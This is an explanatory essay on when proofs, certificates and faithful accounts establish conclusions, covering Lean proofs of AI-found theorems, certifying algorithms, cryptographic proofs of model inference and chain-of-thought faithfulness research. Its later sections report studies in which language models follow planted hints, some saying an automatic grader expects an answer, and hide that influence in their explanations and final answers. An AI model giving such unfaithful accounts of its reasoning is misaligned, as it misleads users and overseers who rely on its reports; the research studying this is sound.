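On 23 November 2026 the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of a conjecture that Leslie Valiant posed in 1979. The conjecture is about the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a matrix, a square table of numbers. For a matrix with top row *a*, *b* and bottom row *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger matrices both are sums of a huge number of products, but only the determinant has minus signs. Mathematicians know efficient ways to calculate the determinant, and Valiant conjectured that there are none for the permanent.

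More exactly, an *algebraic circuit* is a calculation built from additions and multiplications, which can reuse its earlier results. There are circuits for the determinant of an *n*-by-*n* matrix whose size grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. Anthropic's result, as Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains, is that circuits for the permanent need a size of at least about

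2^(*c* (log *n*)^(4/3))

for some positive constant *c*. OpenAI's proof gives a similar bound with 5/4 in place of 4/3. A fixed power *nᵏ* is the same as 2^(*k* log *n*) if the logarithm is to base 2. Since (log *n*)^(4/3) eventually outgrows any fixed multiple of log *n*, the permanent needs circuits larger than any fixed power of *n*. This does not settle the more famous question of whether P = NP. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), writes that he does not expect to see that proof in his lifetime.

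Both companies published Lean versions of their proofs of Valiant's conjecture. According to kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи*, Anthropic's version has about 73,000 lines and accompanies a paper of about 70 pages. A formal proof is a *certificate*, an object that lets a reader check a conclusion without knowing how anyone found it. An internal version of Anthropic's model Claude discovered the proof, but anyone with a suitable computer can run the checker on the file without knowing what Claude tried first, how many attempts failed, or whether the text it wrote along the way matched its computation.

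People can rely on a certificate even when they do not understand the proof. Henry Yuen proved a weaker version of a theorem in quantum computing in 2016. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he presumes that OpenAI's proof of the stronger version is correct because there is supposedly a Lean version, although he finds OpenAI's reasoning document "interesting but opaque". The Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, but at first there was no ordinary paper. Not Boring's *Weekly Dose of Optimism #221* describes 17 million lines of Lean that no human could yet follow.

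Mathematicians still want to understand these proofs. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture since about 2009, spent weeks studying OpenAI's proof of it even though the proof already had a Lean version. *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* (Aaronson, 2026) announces a two-hour talk in which she planned to explain the proof's ideas. In a dialogue on the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow says that people mostly read proofs to learn techniques for proving new theorems.

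### What a reader of a certificate still has to check

The main thing left to check is whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Someone might define odd natural numbers in Lean by *n* = 2*k* − 1 instead of *n* = 2*k* + 1 without noticing that this makes 0 odd. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 2*k* − 1 is 0 when *k* is 0. Lean would then accept a proof that 0 is odd, because the proof is correct for the definition as written, even though that definition doesn't match the intended property.

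NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that Anthropic's documentation for the VP ≠ VNP proof also makes this distinction. Lean checks the statements encoded in the formal files, but this does not automatically establish that they capture everything in the paper. A reader has to check, for example, that the files define circuits and the permanent in the usual way, which is much less work than reading 73,000 lines.

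In other cases the formal proof and the paper differ. The day after the VP ≠ VNP proofs, OpenAI released a proof that any circuit for multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices needs at least *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) notes that the Lean version covers only circuits that never divide. For circuits that do divide, readers have to rely on the paper's argument. In October 2026 a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, does not correspond to the accompanying paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the Lean proof supports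 the theorem but not the paper's argument for it.

A formal statement is easier to trust if it is short or if someone else wrote it earlier. When Claude produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in August 2026, the only Lean that humans wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem, according to Anthropic. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) gave a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone had a proof. The groups that maintain Lean and its mathematics library certified Alpöge's statement as well as his proof.

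The reader also needs to look at the axioms, because Lean lets authors add their own and treats them as true. Mintpath's *p-neq-np-lean* advertises a "machine-verified" proof that P ≠ NP, a problem Fortnow still described as open in December 2026. The proof uses two added axioms, which Mintpath describes as classical results with published proofs. Lean can confirm that the theorem follows from those axioms, but not that they are true or that they state the published results correctly.

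Finally, the checker itself may have a bug. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who had been working on his own Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, took this possibility seriously when he examined Claude's. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* notes that people had recently found bugs in Lean that a program could in principle exploit to prove anything. Buzzard had an AI agent list every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, which left about 100 lines to examine. Another safeguard is to run the proof through separately written checkers. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that Anthropic's VP ≠ VNP proof passed three, so a bug would have to affect all of them to let a false proof through. This is again an argument from reliability, but about the programs that checked the proof rather than the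 model that found it.

### Marking proofs written in ordinary language

Many proofs have no formal version. OpenAI released 372 AI-written results in October 2026, only some of them with Lean certificates. Aaronson mentions that one, on the Hodge conjecture, failed because of a sign error.

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) tests how well language models catch such errors. It uses 435 proofs that three models wrote for 145 competition problems. Five experts marked the proofs from 0 to 7. More than one expert marked 41 per cent of them, and their marks on these were within one point of each other 87.5 per cent of the time. Language models then marked the proofs, with and without a reference solution and a marking scheme. The table compares their marks with the experts'. A positive bias means that the model gave more points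 than the experts on average.

| Marker | Average error without help | Bias without help | Average error with both aids | Bias with both aids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | +0.92 | 0.96 | −0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | +1.50 | 1.34 | +0.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | +2.58 | 1.36 | +0.73 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | +2.61 | 2.20 | +1.82 |

Without a reference solution or marking scheme, all of these models marked too generously. This is a serious fault when most of the proofs are bad, and even the strongest proof-writing model scored 6 or more on fewer than 30 per cent of the problems. A reference solution alone barely helped DeepSeek-R1, which still gave 2.45 points too many, but a marking scheme alone cut its bias to 0.42 points.

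The best system, ProofGrader, used both aids and combined several rounds of marking. Its marks differed from the experts' by an average of 0.93 points. When it chose the best of 16 attempts at each problem, the experts gave its choices an average of 4.14 points. The average was 4.62 when the experts chose, and 2.48 when the choice was made by a simple marker that only judged proofs right or wrong.

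Current models can probably mark better than these, which date from 2024 and 2025. But ProofGrader also needed a marking scheme based on a known solution, which Lean does not need. A model marking the first proof of a previously open problem would have to work without such a scheme.

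## Procedures proved correct in advance

Few people who do long division have proved that it works. They follow the steps and rely on someone else's proof that the method always gives the right answer. A faithful account is most likely to establish that a conclusion is correct when there is a proof like this, because if a procedure is always right and someone accurately reports having followed it, the result must be right.

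### Euclid's algorithm

Suppose the pupil now has to reduce 105/252. He needs the *greatest common divisor* of 105 and 252, the largest whole number that divides both. To find it by Euclid's algorithm, he divides the larger number by the smaller and notes the remainder. He then divides the smaller number by that remainder, and carries on in the same way until nothing is left over:

252 = 2 × 105 + 42

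105 = 2 × 42 + 21

42 = 2 × 21 + 0

The last number he divided by is 21, so that is the greatest common divisor, and 105/252 reduces to 5/12.

Meyer (2015) proves the main step in two lines in *Computing GCD's*, a set of MIT lecture slides. Each division has the form *a* = *qb* + *r*. Any number that divides *b* and *r* also divides *qb* + *r*, which is *a*, and any number that divides *a* and *b* also divides *a* − *qb*, which is *r*. So *a* and *b* have the same common divisors as *b* and *r*, and therefore the same greatest one. For example, the common divisors of 252 and 105 are 1, 3, 7 and 21, and so are those of 105 and 42, and of 42 and 21. The divisions must end, because each remainder is smaller than the one before and none is negative. When they end, the smaller number in the last pair divides the larger, so it is the greatest common divisor of that pair and therefore of the first.

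This works for any two positive whole numbers, so someone who hears the pupil's report can argue:

1. Anyone who carries out Euclid's algorithm on two positive whole numbers ends with their greatest common divisor.
2. The pupil carried out Euclid's algorithm on 252 and 105 and ended with 21.
3. So the greatest common divisor of 252 and 105 is 21.

The argument is deductively valid, whereas Klement's argument from a reliable process was only inductive. It also avoids the generality problem, because a procedure that is right in every case is right in every smaller group of cases too. The success rate of crossing out digits, by contrast, depended on how narrowly we described that method.

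The second premise is stronger than it looks. Suppose the pupil subtracts 210 from 252 and writes 52 instead of 42. He then finds that 105 = 2 × 52 + 1 and that 1 divides 52 exactly, and concludes that the greatest common divisor is 1. He will sincerely say that he used Euclid's algorithm, and he did try to. But "carried out Euclid's algorithm", like "proved", implies success, so it is true of him only if every remainder is right. A report that he tried to follow the algorithm, or thought he had, does not establish that his answer is correct.

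Anyone who argues from a proved procedure therefore relies on:

- the theorem that the procedure always gives the right answer;
- a match between the question the theorem covers and the question at hand;
- faithful execution, meaning that the person or machine really did carry out the procedure.

A procedure that has been proved correct can still give the wrong answer if its inputs are wrong. Euclid's algorithm can be used to find the largest square tiles that exactly cover a rectangular floor. For a floor of 252 by 105 centimetres, it correctly gives 21-centimetre tiles. But if the longer side is really 250 centimetres, those tiles won't fit exactly, and the right size is 5 centimetres.

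### Fetzer's objection

Proving programs correct is almost as old as the computer. *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (McCarthy, 1989) traces it to Alan Turing and John von Neumann, who each showed how to do it for a small program. *Program verification* (Fetzer, 1988), by the philosopher James Fetzer, argues that the whole idea depends on a confusion. In his view, people can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a program is a causal model of that structure and is not a suitable subject for deductive proof. The theorem about Euclid's algorithm is about numbers, but whether a particular computer will display 21 when someone types in 252 and 105 also depends on its chips and power supply.

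There are many examples of the gap. In *Certifying Algorithms*, McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) mention a version of Intel's Pentium chip that divided some numbers wrongly because a built-in table was incomplete. They also describe a mistake in LEDA, a widely used library of algorithms that two of them, Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, had developed. In 1991 LEDA gained a program for deciding whether a network of points and lines is *planar*, meaning that it can be drawn on paper without any lines crossing. The program followed a published algorithm that was well known to be correct. In 1993 a researcher sent Mehlhorn and Näher a network that the program had classified as non-planar, with a drawing of it that had no crossing lines. They took some days to find the bug. Users had accepted the program's results partly because they knew that the algorithm was correct.

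Fetzer's article angered computer scientists. One letter of protest, *Editorial Process Verification*, accused him of misrepresenting the field by claiming that its purpose was to give an absolute guarantee of correctness. In *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, Ladkin (2019) offers a short refutation, which concludes that program verification is possible. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, a statement of what the program should do. If the specification is so weak that it is true whatever happens, anyone can prove in one step that the program meets it.

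Ladkin's reply succeeds against the claim that nobody can ever verify a program. But according to the summary of his article, Fetzer makes a narrower claim, that verification cannot be a generally applicable and completely reliable way to guarantee how programs perform. Ladkin's reply doesn't answer this, because a specification that is true whatever happens guarantees nothing about performance. The letter contains a better reply, which is that the guarantee is not absolute but nobody needed it to be.

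Fetzer's objection affects the premise about execution, because nobody can prove by reasoning alone that a machine did what its designers intended. The argument from the theorem to the answer is still valid. If there is a 99.99 per cent chance that the machine ran as intended, and the theorem and the match are certain, the answer is at least 99.99 per cent likely to be right, since a faulty run can still produce the right answer. Work done by hand has the same weakness, as the pupil who wrote 52 shows. The objection applies to Lean too, since its kernel is also a program running on a physical computer.

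### Certifying algorithms

The bug in LEDA persuaded Mehlhorn and Näher that a program should prove each answer in a way its user can easily check. McConnell and colleagues call an algorithm *certifying* if it produces, along with each answer, a certificate showing that this particular answer is right.

Euclid's algorithm becomes certifying with a little extra bookkeeping. The first division shows that 42 = 252 − 2 × 105. The second shows that 21 = 105 − 2 × 42. Replacing 42 in the second equation by 252 − 2 × 105 gives

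21 = 5 × 105 − 2 × 252.

The certificate is the pair of numbers 5 and −2. To check the answer, the reader confirms that 21 divides both 105 and 252, and that 5 × 105 − 2 × 252 = 525 − 504 = 21. Any number that divides both 105 and 252 also divides the left side of this equation, and so divides 21. No common divisor can therefore be larger than 21.

Both checks are necessary, and only 21 passes both. The number 7 divides 105 and 252 but is not a sum of whole-number multiples of them. The number 42 is such a sum, since it equals 252 − 2 × 105, but it does not divide 105.

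The reader no longer needs to know whether the pupil carried out Euclid's algorithm or just guessed the numbers 5 and −2, or whether his calculator has a faulty chip. Mehlhorn points out in his slides *Certifying Algorithms* that a company could even keep its program secret and publish only the program that checks the certificates.

Some questions need one kind of certificate for "yes" and another for "no". Suppose a host wants to seat her guests at two tables so that nobody sits with anyone they have quarrelled with. If this is possible, a program can output a seating plan as the certificate. If it is impossible, the program can output a loop with an odd number of guests, each of whom has quarrelled with the next and the last with the first. Guests around the loop would have to alternate between the tables, but because their number is odd, the last would end up at the same table as the first.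 This shows the host that no plan will work, even if she does not know the harder theorem that such a loop exists whenever there is no plan.

McConnell and colleagues insist that the check be simple and that the user understand why passing it proves the answer. They know of more than 100 certifying algorithms, including ones for most of the problems in an introductory course. For other problems, nobody has found a convenient certificate. In theory, any deterministic program with a formal proof of correctness can be adapted to produce some kind of certificate without becoming drastically slower, but they admit that the general construction is artificial.

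Fetzer could still object that the checker may go wrong. But the host can check a loop of five quarrels by hand, and a program that checks long certificates is usually much simpler than the one that produced them, so it is easier to get right. If the checker rejects a certificate, the user knows that the answer or the certificate is wrong, a warning that LEDA's users did not have.

### Proofs that a program ran

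If a certificate shows that an answer is correct, it doesn't matter how the answer was reached. Cryptographers have also developed certificates for the process, which show that a particular program produced a particular output. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) gives the example of a program that adds two secret numbers. Someone runs it on 2 and 3 and publishes a proof that the program ran and output 5. Anyone can check the proof without learning the secret numbers.

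The two numbers might have been 1 and 4 or, as Trail of Bits notes, 6 and 4,294,967,295 (0xffffffff in code). The second pair adds up to 4,294,967,301, but the program's results return to zero after 4,294,967,295, so it outputs 5. The proof would be just as valid for this pair, because it establishes what the program did, which differs from ordinary addition when the numbers are large.

Researchers have recently extended this method to language models. A user who sends a question to a company's model gets back some text and cannot tell whether the company used the model it advertised or a cheaper one. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, presents a system for proving statements of the form

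*y* = *F*(*W*, *x*, *r*),

where *x* is the user's prompt, *y* is the reply, *W* stands for the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), *r* is a random seed that the company did not choose, and *F* is the calculation that turns these into a reply. The system translates the calculation into equations between polynomials. Two different polynomials can agree at only a limited number of points, much as two different straight lines cross at most once. So if an equation is false, testing it at a point picked at random from a set of about 2¹²⁴ will almost certainly reveal this. Solberg calculates a soundness error of 2⁻¹⁰³, which is roughly the chance that a single attempt to prove a false statement would succeed.

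For the open model Qwen2.5-32B, producing a proof for a text of 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) took 92.5 seconds, and checking it took 19 seconds. Proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as the model's calculation. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, such proofs used to be many orders of magnitude slower than running the model.

A proof like this is about as strong as evidence for a faithful account can be, but it does not establish that the reply is true. Solberg also tested a version of Qwen3-32B, adapted for these proofs, on 1,319 school mathematics problems. It answered 92.2 per cent of them correctly and about 103 incorrectly. The system could supply a valid proof for each wrong answer, because the model did produce it.

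The word "correct" can obscure this difference. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), who propose a method based on sampling that needs less computation, write that users have no guarantee that a model's responses are correct, and that cryptographic proofs give strong guarantees of correctness. Here a response is "correct" if it comes from running the intended model as intended, so the wrong answers to the 103 school problems count as correct.

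Cryptographic proofs are still useful to someone who wants a true answer, because they show which program produced it. A proof that a program for Euclid's algorithm returned 21 for 252 and 105 establishes that 21 is the greatest common divisor, if someone has also proved that the program is correct for all numbers of that size. No such theorem exists for Qwen3-32B, but Solberg measured its success rate at 92.2 per cent. A user with a school problem similar to those in the test can apply that figure to her answer, because the cryptographic proof shows that it came from the model Solberg tested and not from a cheaper substitute.

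She also has to read the proved statement closely. Language models normally calculate with rounded decimals, and the results can vary slightly with the order in which numbers are added. Solberg's proofs therefore cover a version of each model that uses only whole numbers. The whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B has the same first choice of next token as the ordinary model 86.3 per cent of the time.

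Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a rival system as proving that one specific model generated one specific reply. Solberg points out that by default each FlashProve proof checks only one token, and that a reply someone has cut short passes as a shorter reply. FlashProve's designers used Lean to prove their protocol sound, but they do not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match, so someone has to compare them by hand. This resembles Fetzer's point that a proof about a program cannot guarantee how the program will behave when a machine runs it.

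Mistakes in this kind of code can be serious. Google published a cryptographic proof of how well one of its quantum circuits performed while keeping the circuit secret. Trail of Bits found bugs in Google's code and used them to forge a proof of better performance than Google's.

### Proving how accurate a neural network is

Euclid's algorithm can be proved correct because its steps are simple enough to reason about. Neural networks are harder to reason about because their behaviour depends on a huge number of weights that nobody chose by hand. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to prove results about the performance of such networks by first working out how they operate.

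The researchers trained 151 very small networks to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the networks were right for 99.92 per cent of the possible lists. There are 64⁴ lists, or about 16.8 million, so a network can be run on all of them and its correct answers counted. That count already proves how accurate the network is, but each extra number in the list would multiply the work by more than 64.

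The researchers analyzed how one network found the largest number in a list, and confirmed that the others worked the same way. A component called an attention head gives each number in the list a weight and copies the numbers in proportion to their weights. Each increase of one in a number multiplies its weight by about 3.4. In the list 10, 50, 20, 48, the number 50 gets nearly twelve times the weight of 48, and the others get almost none, so the network outputs 50.

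This description explains the network's success, but it is not yet a proof, because it leaves out small irregularities in the network. To get a proof, the researchers assumed that whatever they had not explained would cause as many errors as possible, and calculated how many lists the network would still get right. They tried 102 ways of doing this, and the table shows some of the results.

| Method | Calculations per network (approx.) | Average accuracy proved |
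|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use the network's structure to test only simpler lists | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the description of how it compares numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder estimates | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second method depends on a theorem that if a network of this design is right on certain lists with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on related lists with four. The shorter proofs save more work but guarantee less. A guarantee of 70.2 per cent means that this proof could not rule out an error rate of about 30 per cent, though the networks may be wrong less often.

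A faithful account of the mechanism contributes to the proof here. Gross and colleagues compared networks that one simplified description fit almost exactly with networks that it fit less well. For proofs of the same length, the guarantee was usually higher when the description was more accurate. A bad description would make the guarantee too low to be useful, but it could not make it false, because the theorem behind each method holds for every network of this design.

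Even a proved accuracy is an average over a stated range of cases. The network copies numbers reliably only if they are above about 6. This hardly affects its average accuracy, because only one list in 7,000 contains only numbers from 0 to 6. But someone who used the network only for such lists could not rely on the 95.3 per cent figure.

The main obstacle to doing this for larger networks is that small errors add up. When the researchers simplified three of the network's tables of weights separately, each simplification introduced only a small error. But they had to allow for the worst way the errors could combine, which was orders of magnitude worse than what actually happened, and the resulting guarantee was trivial. The networks studied had one layer and lacked some components of ordinary language models, which have dozens of layers. The researchers suggest that it may be necessary to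 settle for estimates of what typically happens instead of worst-case guarantees.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends such proofs as a way to test any explanation of how a network works, and lists two later papers that use them. But such a proof requires a formal definition of a right answer. This is easy to write for a task like finding the largest of four numbers, but nobody has one for most questions people ask a chatbot, such as whether the museum is open.

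### What a proof about software covers

Ordinary software is a more promising subject for proof, because programmers write it to do something specific. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argued that AI would soon make proofs about software much cheaper. He reasoned that it does not matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the proof checker will reject it and the model can try again.

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a company that verifies programs, announced results on 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden Errors in Software"), Claude started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned these tests into mathematical specifications and proved that 239 entry points, the places where other programs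 call on the libraries, would not crash under stated conditions. Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, confirmed the proofs. They cover the instructions that a processor carries out, so they do not depend on the program that translated the source code into those instructions, which narrows the gap that worried Fetzer.

The work uncovered bugs that years of testing had missed. One bug, in an image decoder, appears only when the input is about 64 megabytes long and the program has more than 2 gigabytes of memory available. Random testing is very unlikely to include that combination, but a proof must cover every case in its range.

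Anthropic stresses that the libraries are not free of errors. Each proof covers only the property in its specification, and only for inputs up to a set size. The proofs also assume that the program is single-threaded, meaning it does one thing at a time, and that it runs on one type of processor (RISC-V) in a simplified model of Linux. Someone who runs the same library on an ordinary laptop, or gives it a file above the size limit, needs a different proof or must rely on testing.

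Not crashing is also a weak property. A program that answered 1 whenever someone asked for a greatest common divisor would never crash. It would even meet the stronger specification that its answer divide both numbers. The specification has to require the *greatest* common divisor to rule this program out.

A program has a *logic bug* when it breaks a rule it should obey, and it may still run without crashing. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports a logic bug in the security chip design Caliptra that could let a chip run unverified software. Often nobody has written the rule down. Anthropic tested whether its model Claude Mythos 5 could find 21 known logic bugs by trying to construct informal proofs that the code was correct. The model found eight when it had to work out the rules from the code, and all 21 when the researchers told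 it the rules.

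## Whether reported reasoning matches the process that produced the answer

A procedure's success rate, or a proof about the procedure, supports an answer only if the person or machine used that procedure. Often the only evidence that they did is their own account. An honest account can be wrong, as with Sturgeon's milk taster, who judges by smell but thinks she judges by taste. Psychologists and AI researchers have tried to measure how often this happens.

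### What people can report about their own choices

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often cannot say what influenced their judgements. *Stranger than Fiction* describes one of their experiments, which looked like a consumer survey. Some participants chose between four identical pairs of nylon stockings, and they strongly favoured the pair furthest to their right. When the experimenters asked why, people gave reasons, but none of them mentioned the position.

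Nisbett and Wilson also reviewed experiments by others. In one, participants did a learning task while receiving painful electric shocks, then had to do it again. The experimenters told some that the research was very important, and gave others little reason beyond idle curiosity. Those given little reason learned better the second time and had weaker physical reactions to the shocks, as if they had decided the shocks were not so bad. Yet they did not report significantly less pain. In another experiment, people wrote essays against their own opinions and came to agree with what they had written. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they said they had held the new opinion then too.

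Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by judging what would plausibly cause such a choice, not by observing the actual cause. A shopper doesn't think of the position of a pair of stockings as a reason to prefer it, so she doesn't mention it. On this account, people report accurately when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible, but even then they are only making an inference that happens to be right.

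A correct guess about one's own reasons still counts as a faithful account, since the account only has to be accurate. But someone who guesses from what usually influences people will be wrong when the influence is unusual, which is when a listener most needs to know about it. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* points out that it is hard to tell in an experiment whether someone was aware of the process or inferred it correctly, because either could produce an accurate report.

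These experiments used influences that people were unlikely to notice, so they do not show how often ordinary explanations are wrong. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Adam Morris and colleagues tested a more ordinary kind of decision, in which participants chose between options that differed in several attributes, as flats differ in rent and size. The researchers inferred from each person's choices how much weight they gave each attribute, then compared these weights with the ones the person reported. The average correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across studies. Between a third and a half of participants also described their method of choosing entirely correctly, two to three times as many as expected by chance. A group of decision scientists had predicted that people would know much less about their own weights.

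*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) defends introspection on philosophical grounds, arguing that sceptics confuse a decision process with its causes. A shopper might know how she compared the stockings without knowing that their position affected the comparison. This may vindicate her introspection, but it is little help to a friend who wants to know whether the pair on the right is better, because he needs to hear about the effect of position, which she left out.

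### Rival definitions of a faithful chain of thought

Researchers who study language models do not agree on what "faithful" means. Barez and colleagues require a chain of thought to identify all the causally important factors behind an answer and to describe correctly how they led to it. It need not mention every internal calculation. They list four conditions:

- Causal relevance: each step makes a difference. If the model would give the same answer after someone replaced a step with its opposite, the step was irrelevant.
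- Causal dependence: the answer depends on the stated reasoning. Suppose someone adds the false hint "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to the triangle problem. A model that copies 32 into its last step without mentioning the hint has given steps that are not the real basis of its answer.
- Completeness: the text discloses every critical influence.
- Soundness: the steps meet the standards of good reasoning, such as logical correctness.

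Barez and colleagues say that soundness, the last condition, is not strictly required, because a model can itself reason incorrectly, but they then call all four conditions jointly necessary. If soundness were necessary, the pupil's report that he crossed out the sixes would be unfaithful, even though it describes exactly what he did. Their first statement therefore seems better. They value soundness because people can learn more from a model that reasons well, which is a good reason to want it but does not justify including it in the definition of faithfulness.

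*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts a chain of thought with wrong steps as faithful if it truthfully shows how the model reasoned. This definition is hard to apply because nobody could observe the models' internal reasoning directly. Instead, two experts read over 1,000 chains of thought and looked for signs of unfaithfulness, such as skipped steps and one-sided explanations. Their close agreement shows only that they read the texts in the same way. A text that skips a step may accurately record the reasoning of a model that skipped it. About 58 per cent of the texts they labelled unfaithful fell into a category defined by gaps, contradictions or irrelevant reasoning, so the experts were partly judging the logic of the texts.

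*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (Yee, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a text as faithful if it gives "a valid or reasonable argument in support of the final conclusion". This definition partly settles whether a faithful account can establish a conclusion. If the argument is also sound, its conclusion is true by definition, regardless of any experimental results on models. The question remains open only when a premise is false or the argument is merely "reasonable". The definition also doesn't require the argument to match the process that produced the answer.

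*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (Wang, Alazali and Zhong, 2026) defines a chain of thought as faithful only if both the intermediate step and the answer are correct, so by definition a faithful chain cannot have a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues admit that this definition cannot distinguish real step-by-step reasoning from a justification added afterwards, and they offer a second one based on changing the steps.

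Nwadike and colleagues distinguish faithfulness to what the model relied on from the validity of the steps. A researcher can test faithfulness by changing a step and seeing whether the answer changes. She can test validity without access to the model, by checking the arithmetic or running a proof checker.

The choice of definition reverses the verdict on some of the earlier examples.

| Definition | The pupil truthfully says that he crossed out the sixes | Cleo falsely says that she used the opening days and the calendar |
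|---|---|---|
| Nwadike and colleagues; Shen and colleagues | Faithful | Unfaithful |
| Barez and colleagues, if soundness is required | Unfaithful | Unfaithful |
| Yee and colleagues | Unfaithful | Faithful |
| Wang and colleagues, first definition | Unfaithful | Faithful |

Cleo's case also shows the weakness of judging whether an account is faithful by reading it. The two experts who labelled texts for Shen and colleagues would have found nothing wrong with her story.

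### Planted hints

The commonest test of faithfulness gives a model a reason for its answer that the researchers know about in advance. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did it in four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
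4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

In early tests, models' explanations often left out what had influenced their answers. Barez and colleagues recount that Turpin and colleagues always put the right option in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed this pattern even when it led to a wrong answer, but their explanations never mentioned it. In 2025 Chen and colleagues tested two models trained to reason at length before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it had followed about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent.

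In 2026 Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions and found 10,276 cases in which a text hint had changed the answer. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each chain of thought depended on the hint. A second method searched for phrases such as "the professor believes" and counted any match as an acknowledgement. A panel of three language models then judged the chains of thought with no match.

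| What the hint said | Changed answers | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question gives this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
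| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The gap is widest for the professor. A text that mentions him and then argues for his answer on other grounds passes the phrase search but may fail when a judge asks whether the argument depends on him. This probably explains much of the gap.

Acknowledgement rates also varied widely between models. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged 39.7 per cent of the hints it followed and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale 89.9 per cent. The variation had little to do with model size. In a smaller comparison, *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) reported rates of 89.4 per cent for Qwen3-8B and 54.3 per cent for the larger DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B.

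These percentages vary between studies of the same model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39 per cent in Chen and colleagues' study, 59 per cent in Chua and Evans's, and 74.8 per cent in Young's, or 94.8 per cent by his second method. Young's hints were more explicit than Chen's, his judge was more lenient, and the model may have changed between the two studies. The content of the hint also matters. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones.

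Acknowledgements of a hint often appear only in the chain of thought, so someone who reads only the final answer would usually not learn about the hint. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but in only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned hints in 93 per cent of its chains of thought and in none of its final answers.

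This omission can badly mislead a reader who relies on a model's past accuracy. Without hints, DeepSeek-R1 answered 86.9 per cent of Young's questions correctly. A reader who sees an ordinary-looking explanation might assume its answer is just as likely to be right. But the hints pointed to wrong answers, so any answer that followed one was wrong.

### The objection that hint tests are too strict

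Zaman and Srivastava objected in 2025 that such tests overstate unfaithfulness. In Nwadike and colleagues' summary, the tests require a faithful account to mention everything that influenced the model, and so treat an incomplete account as one that played no part in producing the answer. Suppose the professor's opinion leads a model to reconsider option C and come up with a good argument for it, and the model writes down the argument without mentioning the professor. The hint then affected the answer through the written reasoning, so that reasoning helped produce the answer even though it is incomplete.

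Faithfulness also looks much higher by other measures, such as one called faithful@k, which gives the model several attempts. Part of any such rise is simple arithmetic. If a model has a 25 per cent chance of mentioning a hint in each response, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten responses mentions it is

1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.94.

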